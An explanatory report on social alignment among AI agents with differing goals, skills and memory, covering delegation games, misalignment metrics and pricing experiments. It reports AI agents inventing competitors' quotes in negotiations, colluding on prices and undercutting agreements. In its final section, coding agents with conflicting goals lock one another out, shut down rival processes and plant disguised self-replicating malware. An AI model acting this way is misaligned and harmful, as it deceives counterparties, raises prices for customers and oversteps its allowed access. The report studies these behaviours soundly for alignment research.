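# Social alignment among AI agents with different goals, skills and memory

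## What social alignment means and how agents can differ

Social alignment means that a set of AI systems, taken together, serves all the people its behavior affects. Most work on AI alignment covers only whether one system does what the people in charge of it want. Social alignment has become a practical concern because companies now let software agents set prices, bargain with suppliers and edit shared code, often where other companies' agents are doing the same.

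An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. The agents in this report are mostly large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) connected to tools, so their output can trigger actions such as posting a price or sending an email. The definition has no sharp boundary. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing a goal, so a robot counts as an agent while it is working but not once it is sent for scrap metal.

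An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. A population is all the agents that act in one shared environment, whoever runs them. Populations often form without anyone designing them. For example, when two shops on the same street buy pricing software from different vendors, the two programs form a population.

### Whose goals count

Korinek and Balwit complain that writers on alignment refer to "our" goals without saying who "we" are. They distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. They use "operator" to mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system. In most of the cases below, the operator is also the principal.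 This report uses "individual alignment" for what they call direct alignment.

Individual alignment can fail because the principal misjudges her own goal, because the goal is miscommunicated to the agent, or because the agent receives the right goal and acts on it badly. Korinek and Balwit illustrate the third failure with a developer, Ted, who builds a résumé screener and leaves race out of the training data because he wants no racial bias. The system reproduces the bias anyway by using names, addresses and schools that correlate with race.

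Korinek and Balwit illustrate a failure of social alignment with a recommendation model that a developer, Mark, builds to maximize engagement on a social network. The model does this, but it also sharply increases political polarization, and when Mark finds out he changes nothing. The model has served its operator and harmed a great many other people. In a second version of the example, Mark is dismayed by the polarization. Korinek and Balwit count this as a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. The software and the harm are the same in both versions, so identifying the kind of failure requires knowing what the operator wanted as well as how the system behaved.

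Recent tests show this ambiguity. Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run simulated vending-machine businesses, had several models compete with one another. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Anthropic's Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. It also noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law, but later moved toward similar coordination. For an operator who wants profit by any means, this agent is individually aligned, but a real shop owner facing an antitrust suit would probably disagree.

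*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) measures the trade-off between competitive success and honesty more directly. In its simulated markets, optimizing language models for competitive success raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In its simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. Real customers and voters may well react differently, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

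Economists call a harm of this sort an externality, meaning an effect on someone who did not agree to it and receives no compensation. Korinek and Balwit accept some externalities, as long as the balance of benefits and harms is the one society would choose. For example, a tool that creates a lot of value may be worth having even if it displaces some jobs. Most societies also let a company take customers from a rival by improving its AI system, because consumers gain. This standard assumes that society has a view on the right balance.

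Ideally, a social welfare function would supply that view by scoring every possible outcome. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's utility, while a Rawlsian one counts only the worst-off person's. But Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that no general method turns individual rankings into a complete and rational social ranking unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking. Suppose nearly everyone agrees that A is better than B and better than C, but people are split between B and C. A system that picks B when A is available is socially misaligned, but there is no right answer between B and C. Larger groups agree on less, so the ranking has more gaps for all of humanity than for a club or a firm.

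All of this judges one system at a time, which is not enough for a population, because harm can arise from how several systems respond to one another even when none of them does anything objectionable alone. The term therefore needs a broader definition, under which a population is socially aligned when its joint behavior serves all the people it affects.

### Agreement between agents

Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that researchers who study groups of learning agents often use "alignment" to mean bringing the agents' objectives into line with each other, or with a collective objective, so that they finish a shared task. Agents can be aligned in this sense without being aligned with people. For example, two pricing agents that settle on a high price have matching objectives, but their customers pay more. From here on,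 "alignment" means alignment with people, and "agreement" means that agents' objectives match each other.

Carichon and colleagues argue that agents must fit the objectives of the task, human values, and the preferences of their particular users all at once. They say that researchers who work on these separately will miss how a fix for one damages another.

They illustrate social alignment with an earthquake response in which agents acting for a humanitarian NGO, two national governments and a commercial logistics provider must deliver medical aid under time pressure. The agents negotiate over airspace, routes and the allocation of supplies. They mostly agree on the task, since all of them want effective delivery, though some have side objectives such as publicity, profit or political leverage. Human values require them to protect life, operate transparently, respect international law and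 sovereignty, and distribute aid without bias. The conflict comes from their users' preferences. The NGO wants aid to follow need, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the logistics firm wants to keep costs low and fulfill its contract. A plan that moves the most crates per hour, or a compromise that satisfies both governments, could succeed at the task and still skip the worst-hit area.

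Carichon and colleagues propose a standard they call "holistic alignment". An agent meets it if its objectives agree with those of the other agents well enough to get the task done, without compromising the balance and plurality of users' preferences and values, and while ensuring humanity's well-being. This standard is demanding, and it may be impossible to meet when preferences conflict. For example, if both governments want the last crate, one of them must go without. Carichon and colleagues concede that an optimal solution may not exist. They recommend using explicit metrics to choose among Pareto-optimal compromises, in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, but researchers have yet to build most of these metrics. Their position paper includes no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence about group behavior comes from studies of people.

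### Goals, skills and memory scope

Agents that share an environment are heterogeneous if they differ in goals, skill or memory. Their goals differ when they pursue different outcomes, usually because they serve different principals. Skill is how well an agent achieves its goal, whatever that goal is. The delegation game, a formal model, has separate measures for goals and skills. Memory scope covers what an agent has observed, how long it keeps that information, and who else can read or change it.

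Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, changed one of these differences at a time in a single simulated market. Pairs of sellers, built on the open model DeepSeek-R1, set prices each period. Each seller saw its own price, demand and profit, but not the formula that determined demand. In the baseline, the researchers prompted both sellers to pursue profit over a long horizon. To vary goals, they gave one seller a short horizon. To vary memory scope, they gave the two sellers unequal access to competitors' past prices. Model size was the experiment's closest match for skill, and they varied it by pairing a model with 32 billion parameters with one with 14 billion.

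| Pair of sellers | What differs | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | Nothing | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | Goals | 10% |
| One with more price data, one with less | Memory scope | 7% |
| One large model, one small, both patient | Skill | 21% |

Models of unequal size took longer to settle than models of equal size, and they took on different roles, with the larger model keeping the price high and the smaller one following. Parameter count is a crude measure of skill, and this is one simplified market, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the table shows that differences between agents can be useful, since differences in goals and memory helped the buyers by making it harder for the sellers to keep prices up.

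Agents can also differ in ways that goals, skills and memory do not fully cover. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran a four-seller market with small, cheap models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Every seller got the same instruction to maximize long-run profit and the same record of the last 20 periods. Every Google seller opened at a price of 3.00 and every Anthropic seller at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each. This looks more like a habit of each model than a difference in skill, although one could call it skill because both prices are well above the 2.05 at which the four firms would jointly earn the most. Such habits would fit in Carichon and colleagues' list of how agents differ, which includes decision strategies that vary with personality traits.

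*Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar-sounding scheme that sorts alignment by competence (the knowledge, skills or behaviors a model needs), transience (whether these apply in general or only for a particular time and place) and audience (one person, a small group, a community or everyone). The scheme helps a developer decide what to align one model to, but it does not compare agents that interact.

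### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory has a standard example of how agents that each serve their own principal can fail all their principals together. In the prisoner's dilemma two agents choose at the same moment, without a binding agreement, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs, with the first agent's given first, are these:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
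| First agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, an agent scores 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, it scores 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So an agent does best for its principal by defecting, whatever it expects the other to do. If both agents act this way, each scores 1. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

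Mutual defection is also a poor outcome. An outcome is Pareto optimal when nobody can do better without someone doing worse, and mutual defection is not, because both agents would prefer 3 to 1. The other three outcomes are Pareto optimal, including the lopsided ones, since any move away from 5 and 0 leaves the agent that has 5 with less. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't measure fairness, so it is not enough on its own for choosing an aid plan. Welfare, a single measure of how well all principals do together, does separate the outcomes. If it is the sum of the payoffs, mutual cooperation scores 6, the lopsided outcomes 5 and mutual defection 2. A social dilemma is a situation like this one, in which each agent's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would. Both agents can be perfectly aligned with their own principals and still lose two thirds of the available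 welfare by defecting.

Repetition can change the result. Suppose the two agents meet again and again, and each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction δ of the same payoff now, so that a patient agent has a δ close to 1. Suppose also that each cooperates until the first defection and defects forever after. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger, and Keppo and colleagues use it in the model behind their experiment. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting at once brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

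$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \geq 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is, when } \delta \geq \frac{1}{2}.$$

An agent with a discount factor (δ) of 0.3 will defect in the first round however patient its partner is. The short-sighted seller in Keppo and colleagues' market follows the same logic. The threat of punishment also works only if the partner notices the defection, which a seller with poor access to its rival's past prices cannot reliably do.

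The sellers' payoffs in that model come in the same order as 5, 3, 1 and 0. A seller earns most by undercutting a rival that holds a high price, less when both hold a high price, less again when both compete, and least when it holds the high price alone. In Lee's market, four sellers at the joint-monopoly price earn 0.20 each. If one cuts its price to 1.50, its profit rises to 0.34 and each rival's drops to 0.08, about what they would earn under full competition. Reece (2026) quotes an example from TechCrunch about one of Andon Labs' simulated vending markets, where all the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and it promptly cut its own price to $2.14.

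In a market, though, sellers who "cooperate" with each other form a cartel. The buyers are not players in the game, so its payoffs omit their losses, and the outcome with the highest total welfare for the sellers may be bad once the buyers are counted. Whether escaping a social dilemma is an improvement therefore also depends on how it affects people outside the game.

### What a guarantee would have to cover

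Results for one mix of agents can be a poor guide to how another mix will behave, and no single principal picks the mix its agent will meet in use. Four models can fill four seller seats in 35 different combinations. Lee tested 11 of these markets, with 20 runs each: the four single-model markets, the six two-and-two combinations, and the market with one seller per model. On an index where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is full monopoly profit, the single-model markets averaged 0.40, while the market with one of each scored 0.02. The market with two Google and two Anthropic sellers scored 0.92, higher than either model reached alone. These differences are tentative, since none of the seven mixing effects Lee tested stays statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The differences in stability were starker. Markets with only Anthropic sellers settled on a price in 19 of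 20 runs, while markets with two Anthropic and two OpenAI sellers did so in 3 of 20.

The number of agents also matters. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, three patient sellers priced 36% above the competitive level, while five priced 3% above it.

Testing every mix of agents quickly becomes impractical. If each of Lee's four models could also have a long or a short horizon, and full or partial data, there would be 16 kinds of seller and 3,876 possible four-seller markets. Certifying each agent separately would take far less work, but *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that populations of individually aligned agents can still end up in misaligned states. A guarantee of social alignment would have to hold for every mix of agents that may meet, including untested ones, so it requires an argument about a whole class of agents. The condition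 on δ is a small example. Any two agents that play grim trigger with a δ of at least one half can sustain cooperation in the game above, whoever built them and whether or not anyone has tested them together. The condition no longer applies once either agent cannot see what the other did.

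## The delegation game, a model that separates goals from skills

Arguing about a whole class of agents requires a model in which their goals and skills can vary separately. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) presents one. In a delegation game, each principal hands every decision to its own agent, and the agents then play a game with one another. Every outcome has two sets of payoffs, one for the agents and one for the principals.

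In the running example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. The cars prefer the autobahn, but congestion leaves them worse off if they pick the same road. The first car's passenger would rather see the beach.

| First car, second car | Cars' payoffs | Passengers' payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
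| Beachfront, autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car does best on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get a total of 5 out of a possible 10. This happens partly because the first car's goals differ from its passenger's, which Sourbut and colleagues call a problem of control. The cars also fail to avoid each other, which is a problem of cooperation. Better cooperation alone would not be enough, because the cars' total is 8 whenever they take different roads, while the passengers' total is 10 if the first car takes the beachfront and only 6 if the second one does.

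### The four measures

Control and cooperation each depend on both goals and skill, so the model has four measures, all running from 0 to 1.

Individual alignment (IA) compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. The same preferences can appear as different numbers, since doubling every payoff or adding 10 to each changes nothing about what an agent would choose. Sourbut and colleagues therefore put each utility function *u* into a standard form, by subtracting a baseline *c* and dividing by the size *m* of what remains. In their experiments *c* is the average payoff over all outcomes and *m* is ordinary Euclidean length. With a hat marking the principal and ν marking the standard form,

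$$\mathrm{IA}_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\, m(\hat u_{\nu,i} - u_{\nu,i}).$$

IA is 1 when agent and principal have identical preferences and 0 when they have opposite ones. With a simpler *c* and *m* that give round numbers, the first car scores 1/3 and the second 5/6. IA counts every outcome, including those the agents would never reach, because the outcomes they reach depend on their skill.

Individual capability (IC) is an agent's skill at pursuing whatever goal it has. It measures where the agent's payoff falls between the worst and best it could get with the other agents' behavior held fixed. If the worst is 0, the best is 10 and the agent gets 9, its IC is 0.9 and its shortfall, ε, is 0.1. When no agent has a shortfall, the agents are playing a Nash equilibrium; otherwise, they are playing an approximate one, in which each gets most of what it could.

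Collective alignment (CA) is a measure of agreement, since it compares the agents' goals with each other's and leaves the principals out:

$$\mathrm{CA} = 1 - \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\, m(\mu - u_{\nu,i}), \qquad \mu = \frac{\sum_i (u_i - c_i)}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

Here μ is the goal of an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's welfare. CA falls as the real agents' goals move away from μ, and agents with more at stake count for more. The two cars have a CA of 1/3.

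Collective capability (CC) measures how far agents get beyond what self-interest alone would produce. Let $W_{\max}$ be the highest total the agents could reach, $W_0$ the total in their worst Nash equilibrium, and $W_\epsilon$ the total in their worst approximate equilibrium, given their individual skill. The agents have a CC of δ if they reach at least $W_\epsilon + \delta\,(W_{\max} - W_0)$. The definition is the same whether they do so by talking, making binding promises or following a norm.

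The gap between $W_{\max}$ and $W_0$ comes from the price of anarchy, a standard measure of how much selfish play can reduce welfare in the worst case. The loss is not always large. In single-item auctions where the winner pays its own bid, every equilibrium reaches at least 63.2% of the best possible welfare, a known result cited in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026).

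### The bound on lost welfare

The main theorem limits how much the principals can lose compared with their best possible total. Sourbut and colleagues average over principals, and multiplying their bound by the number of principals gives totals:

$$\hat W_{\max} - \hat W \;\le\; 4K\sum_i \hat m_i\,(1-\mathrm{IA}_i) \;+\; r\big[(W_0 - W_\epsilon) + (1-\mathrm{CC})(W_{\max}-W_0)\big] \;+\; R.$$

The sum over *i* is the loss from agents with the wrong goals. Each term includes $\hat m_i$, the size of the principal's utility function, because a misaligned agent can do more damage when its principal has more at stake. The constant *K* converts the distance between two utility functions into the largest gap on any single outcome. *K* can be 1 for Euclidean length.

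Inside the square brackets, $W_0 - W_\epsilon$ is the loss from individual mistakes, and the part with CC is the loss from failing to cooperate. Both are in the agents' units, and *r* converts them into the principals' units.

The remainder *R* arises because agents who cooperate perfectly may still give one principal's interests more weight than another's. It disappears if every agent's utilities are on the same scale relative to its principal's, or if the agents all have the same preferences.

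Agreement also has a bound of its own. Let the ideal total be what everyone would get if each could have a favorite outcome at the same time. Then

$$W_{\text{ideal}} - W_{\max} \;\le\; K \sum_i m_i\,(1-\mathrm{CA}).$$

The same applies to the principals, based on how much they agree with each other. If they want incompatible things, even perfect agents can't satisfy them all.

### Two faithful assistants

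Suppose Ana and Ben each have an assistant, and the assistants play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Each assistant has exactly the same goals as its user and always plays its best response, so IA and IC are both 1. Both assistants defect, and Ana and Ben get a total of 2 when they could have got 6.

The bound equals the users' loss of 4. The goal term is zero because IA is 1, and the mistake term is zero because IC is 1. The assistants' utilities are the users' own, so *r* is 1 and *R* is zero. That leaves (1 − CC)(6 − 2), which is 4 because CC is 0. Sourbut and colleagues use a harsher version of the same game to prove that faithful, skilled agents can lose almost the entire range between the best and worst conceivable totals.

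Changing the assistants gives some odd results:

| Assistants | Users' total |
|---|---|
| IA = 1, IC = 1, CC = 0 | 2 |
| CC rises to 1 | 6 |
| IC falls to 0.7: each cooperates by mistake 30% of the time | 3.62 on average |
| IA falls to 0 for both | 6 |
| IA falls to 0 for both and CC rises to 1 | 2 |

The straightforward fix is to raise CC, which raises the guaranteed total to 2 + 4 × CC. Language models can sometimes close this gap with a little prompting. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents in a repeated bidding game were advised to signal cooperation by bidding well below the Nash equilibrium and to match low bids. Over successive runs of ten rounds, they lowered their bids and settled on the outcome with the highest welfare for the bidders. This is weak evidence that agents would find the cooperative plan unaided, since the prompt described it. Low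 bids are also presumably bad for whoever collects the money.

Lower skill helps Ana and Ben because an assistant's only possible mistake is to cooperate. In some other games, small mistakes greatly reduce the total. Suppose two agents each choose A, B or C, and A is always the best choice. If both choose A, each earns 100. If the other agent chooses B, an agent earns 10 by choosing A, 9 by choosing B and 0 by choosing C. Two agents that both choose B each get 90% of the most they could earn given the other's choice, so they have an IC of 0.9, but their total is 18 instead of 200. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such games exist however slight the agents' imperfection.

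In the rows where IA is 0, each assistant wants the opposite of what its user wants. Cooperating always lowers the payoff of the user whose assistant does it, so both hostile assistants cooperate, and Ana and Ben get 6. The assistants are now in a prisoner's dilemma themselves. If they learn to work together, they will both defect and the users will be back at 2. Better cooperation between agents is therefore good for principals only if the agents have roughly the right goals.

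Sourbut and colleagues say that solving all four problems is in general both necessary and sufficient for good outcomes. The hostile assistants are an exception to "necessary" because they reach a good outcome without solving all four, but only by luck. The bound is far from tight here. With IA at 0 and the normalization from the experiments, the goal term alone allows a loss of about 31, although the total in this game can never be more than 4 below the best. Even if CC is 1, the bound excludes no possible outcome unless the two assistants' IA averages above 0.87.

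The sufficiency result is also weaker when the assistants' payoffs are on different scales. Suppose Ana's assistant has the same preferences as before, but all its payoffs are ten times as large. Its IA is still 1. If the assistants now cooperate perfectly, they will choose the outcome with the highest total in their own units, where Ana's assistant defects and Ben's cooperates (50 + 0, against 30 + 3 for mutual cooperation). Ana gets 5 and Ben gets 0, whereas each would get 3 from mutual cooperation. The outcome is Pareto optimal, which is all that Sourbut and colleagues can prove in such cases.

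Agreement is harder to vary alone, because assistants that share their users' goals disagree as much as their users do. In this game CA is about 0.08. Telling both assistants to maximize the users' total payoff would raise CA to 1 and make them cooperate, but it would lower each assistant's IA to about 0.45. CA can rise while IA stays at 1 only if the users want more similar things.

Even that may not help. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and whoever claimed less gets 2 extra, taken from the other player. The players want nearly the same thing, and CA is about 0.92. But if both claim 100, either can get 101 by claiming 99, and the same reasoning leads them down to 2. In the only Nash equilibrium they get 4 in total, when they could have had 200. As the range of possible claims grows, CA approaches 1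 and the share of welfare lost approaches 100%. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites Sourbut and colleagues, among others, when it warns that capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can still produce disasters. The proof shows that this can happen but not how often it does, and people asked to play a game like this might well just claim 100.

### Random games and limited observations

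The paper's experiments use randomly generated games that no AI system plays. Sourbut and colleagues varied one measure while holding the others at 0.9, and at each step they generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each. For each game, they listed the outcomes that agents with the given capabilities might reach, then averaged the principals' welfare over those outcomes.

Welfare rose with all four measures. Goals mattered more than capabilities, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. They repeated the exercise with up to about 1,000 outcomes and with the other measures fixed at values from 0 to 1. The pattern held, but the bounds were looser in larger games and when the other measures were fixed at lower values. In a separate set of 100,000 simulated games, principals could lose welfare even when every agent was faithful and cooperated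 perfectly, if the agents' utilities were on uneven scales.

The finding that capability helps is unsurprising, because the simulation picks outcomes by the agents' welfare. The comparison between goals and capabilities is more informative, but random payoffs may not resemble those of a market or a shared codebase.

In practice nobody has the full payoff table, so the paper also tests how well one can estimate the measures from a sample of outcomes and their payoffs. Alignment is fairly easy to estimate, because one can compare the agent's and principal's payoffs on the sampled outcomes. Capability is harder, because it depends on what the agents could have achieved but didn't. It also requires observing the agents both alone and together. For example, an assistant that cooperates with a cooperating partner gets 3 when it could have gotten 5 by defecting, so someone who judged it as a lone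 player would give it an IC of 0.

If payoffs are never negative, dividing the lowest total payoff the agents reach together by the highest gives an upper limit on CC. For example, if Ana's and Ben's assistants reach joint totals of 5 and 6, their CC is at most 5/6, and the true value is 0.75. But this works only if the sample includes every outcome that the agents' capabilities allow. Two assistants that defect every time give 2/2 = 1, which doesn't rule out perfect cooperation. In tests on 100 random games of various sizes, with up to 10,000 outcomes, the estimates of alignment were much more accurate than those of capability. All of these estimates require observing the agents' own payoffs, and language models have no built-in payoffs to observe.

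### A measure for whole populations

The model in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) needs less information. It adapts a model of how divided people are over controversial topics to populations that can include both people and AI agents. In each problem area, such as grocery shopping, every member has at most one goal, and each pair of goals has a conflict score from 0 (compatible) to 1 (mutually exclusive). Misalignment in an area is the probability that two members picked at random have incompatible goals there, so two members can be aligned on groceries and misaligned on something else.

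If all goals in an area are mutually exclusive, and $n_g$ of the *N* members hold goal *g*, misalignment is

$$\frac{\sum_{g<h} 2\,n_g n_h}{N(N-1)}, \quad \text{which for an even split over } G \text{ goals is} \quad \frac{N}{N-1}\cdot\frac{G-1}{G}.$$

Four agents split evenly between two goals have a misalignment score of 2/3, and a hundred agents split the same way score 0.505. As an evenly split population grows, its score approaches (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of goals. This limit is 1/2 for two goals and 3/4 for four. By Kierans and colleagues' formula, an evenly split finite population always scores above this limit, although they call it an upper bound. Uneven splits score lower. For example, a hundred agents split 90 to 10 score 0.18.

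To combine problem areas, Kierans and colleagues let each member give each area a weight between 0 and 1. In each area, they multiply each pair's conflict by the geometric mean of the two members' weights, then they average the results over all areas.

Their simulations mostly confirm what the formulas imply. With random goals, scores varied widely in small populations and settled near (G − 1)/G in larger ones. The number of problem areas did not affect this value, because the overall score is an average. Misalignment peaked when goals were evenly spread. In an area with two goals, misalignment fell to zero when the holders of one goal gave the area no weight.

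One case study has a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. Their goals barely conflict over groceries, where the system saves the customer time, so Kierans and colleagues set every conflict score there to 0.1. For household goods, the system pushes late-night purchases that the customer regrets, so they set the conflict between the system and the customer to 0.9. The resulting misalignment is 0.09 for groceries, 0.42 for household goods and 0.26 overall. This ordering follows from the inputs, which they chose by hand.

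The other case study, in which a self-driving car meets an unexpected pedestrian, is more troubling for the measure. It has eight problem areas, including hitting the pedestrian, running a red light and blocking the route. Kierans and colleagues took the car's weights from the penalties in a driving simulator and estimated the pedestrian's. They simulated 1,000 cars and pedestrians in varying proportions. Misalignment stayed low almost throughout, even with every conflict score set to 1, which they trace to the low weights on most areas. With their weights, an even mix of cars and pedestrians scores about 0.11 overall but 0.35 on hitting the pedestrian. So the way someone divides a situation into problem areas can hide misalignment on the one that matters most.

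The score also depends on headcount. If 99 sellers want a high price and one buyer wants a low one, misalignment is 0.02, although the buyer may be paying far too much. The score is calculated only from the agents' goals, so Ana's and Ben's assistants get the same score whether their users end up with 2 or 6. It is best understood as a measure of the potential for conflict in a population. The delegation game better predicts the outcome of that conflict, but it needs much more data.

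### Shared agents, bystanders and memory

The delegation game pairs each principal with exactly one agent, and only agents can act, so a scheduling assistant that serves a whole office doesn't fit. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that an agent with several principals must somehow aggregate their interests, because an action that benefits one user may harm another. IA has no obvious value for such an agent, because there are several principals to compare the agent with. People with no agent, such as the buyers in a market run by pricing software, count only if someone adds them as principals. The model from Kierans and colleagues can include these people directly, as it does with the customer in the shopping example, but it doesn't represent differences in power.

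Neither model includes memory. Kierans and colleagues measure a population's goals at one moment, though one can repeat the measurement over time. Sourbut and colleagues deliberately leave out how much time and memory an agent has and consider only how well it performs.

A delegation game can still include memory if we treat repeated play as one large game whose strategies are rules for responding to what the agent remembers. One round of memory is enough for grim trigger, since an assistant can cooperate if both sides cooperated in the last round and defect otherwise. Without memory, even patient assistants can't sustain cooperation. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium however much they remember, so $W_0$ stays at 2 per round, and the benefit of memory appears as a higher CC.

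But CC is a single number for the group. If Ana's assistant remembers the last round and Ben's remembers nothing, Ben's assistant can't punish a defection, so Ana's has no reason to cooperate. CC will be low, but none of the four measures will show that Ben's assistant needs a better memory. Unequal access to past prices had a similar effect on Keppo and colleagues' sellers.

More memory isn't always better for cooperation either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports on seven language models in four repeated social dilemmas, with nine history lengths and 500 rounds per run. Longer histories often reduced cooperation because the agents became less forgiving and more defensive, although some combinations of model and game stayed highly cooperative. The payoffs in each game were the same at every history length, so if the agents' goals also stayed fixed, IA, CA and Kierans and colleagues' score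 would all stay the same. CC would change, but seeing the change would require measuring it again at each history length. A team of agents that passed a cooperation test with short histories could fail the same test after an upgrade that gives them more memory.

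## Three coding agents with incompatible goals

Goals are easier to isolate than memory, because a researcher can give copies of one model different instructions and keep everything else the same. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment that did this with three copies of the same Claude model. Each copy ran on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and had to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. One agent had to move it to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. The backend ran on a fourth machine that all three could reach, and at first none of them knew the others existed. The experiment ran for 120 four-hour episodes per model.

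Because the three agents were copies, they had the same skills, tools and habits, and each started out knowing equally little about the others. They differed only in their target language. If they fought, the cause couldn't be a strong agent exploiting a weak one, or a difference in how two companies trained their models.

The setup isolates the effect of incompatible goals well but not perfectly, because the agents' memories diverged as soon as they started working. Some of the fighting may also come from sharing a server, and a control group of three agents with the same target language would show whether it does. Mythos 5 agents have clashed over shared resources even when their tasks didn't conflict. A faulty setup for solving math problems gave some of them the same files and usage limit, and many shut down the other agents while trying to protect themselves.

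The backend can run in only one language, so at most one of the three migrating agents can succeed. The agents' misalignment in every episode is 1, the maximum on Kierans and colleagues' measure, but the episodes ended very differently.

### How the fights ended

All the models Anthropic tested soon mistakenly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, when each was only following its own instructions. The agents locked one another out of accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs, and disguised their own code, sometimes as a rival's. Anthropic calls some of this code self-replicating malware. At least one Mythos Preview agent reasoned that locking the others out could harm real colleagues, but it weighed this against an endless fight that would make the live service unusable.

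Anthropic sorts the endings into four kinds. A run ends by force if one agent cuts off the others' access, in passivity if all but one give up, and in a truce if every agent agrees to some resolution, such as standing down. Any other run counts as unsettled.

| Model | How its runs ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Mostly by force or not at all, with dozens of runs unsettled after four hours |
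| Opus 4.8 | Mostly settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Mostly settled within two hours, with some truces after a lockout |
| Sonnet 5 | Second-highest share of truces |
| Mythos 5 | Truce in 98% of runs, some after a lockout |

Anthropic counts about 118 of Mythos 5's 120 runs (98%) as truces, based only on how they ended. In some of them, one agent first won by force, then undid the lockout and made peace. In a company's live systems, a lockout like that could cause an outage before the agents made peace.

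In many truces, the agents apologized in shared files or in the notes that programmers attach to code changes. They removed their malicious code, explained that their goals conflicted and asked for a person to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity. I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," referring to a hidden background program. Most users would probably have wanted their agents to ask for help at the start.

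Passivity also ends the conflict, but it favors whichever agent refuses to give up. A company that judged coding agents only by how often they finish their tasks could end up choosing the most stubborn ones.

Anthropic says that behavior in a real deployment inspired the experiment. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), an unsigned commentary, objects that Anthropic cites no specific cases. It also points out that the researchers assigned the contradictory tasks and gave the agents full administrator rights, two conditions that rarely occur together in normal use. The experiment is therefore evidence of how such a conflict can unfold, but it doesn't measure how often one arises.

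### Capability and cooperation

The table doesn't clearly show that agents become more cooperative as they become more capable. Mythos 5, the most capable model Anthropic had trained when it came out in June 2026, reached the most truces. But *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, points out that Sonnet 5 came second. It reached more truces than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, even though Sonnet is a smaller and cheaper line of models than Opus or Mythos.

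The Mythos models also often locked the others out before looking for a peaceful solution. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can resort to force sooner. It describes prosociality, a tendency to act with regard for others, as "orthogonal" to other capabilities. That may be too strong, because there are only six models and the two oldest did worst, so a weak link between capability and truces would fit the results about as well as no link.

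Anthropic suspects that to resolve such conflicts themselves, agents need the foresight to predict how others will react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do, and the judgment to stop and defer to a person when their instructions are ambiguous. Better reasoning may well help with foresight. Stopping is harder to get right, because developers also want agents that can get past obstacles without help. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, worries in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that harder training will make agents overeager, so that even subtle setup mistakes could cause conflict between agents that are supposed to cooperate.

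Tests of one agent at a time would not have predicted these results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, which covers its pre-release tests, rates the model's alignment as comparable to Opus 4.8's and slightly weaker than Mythos Preview's. Mythos 5 also took reckless or destructive actions for a user's goal somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. Yet it reached more truces than either of the other models. These results are compatible because a run with a destructive lockout can still end in a truce. Someone choosing a model for a shared codebase from the single-agent results alone would have had a reason to prefer Mythos Preview.

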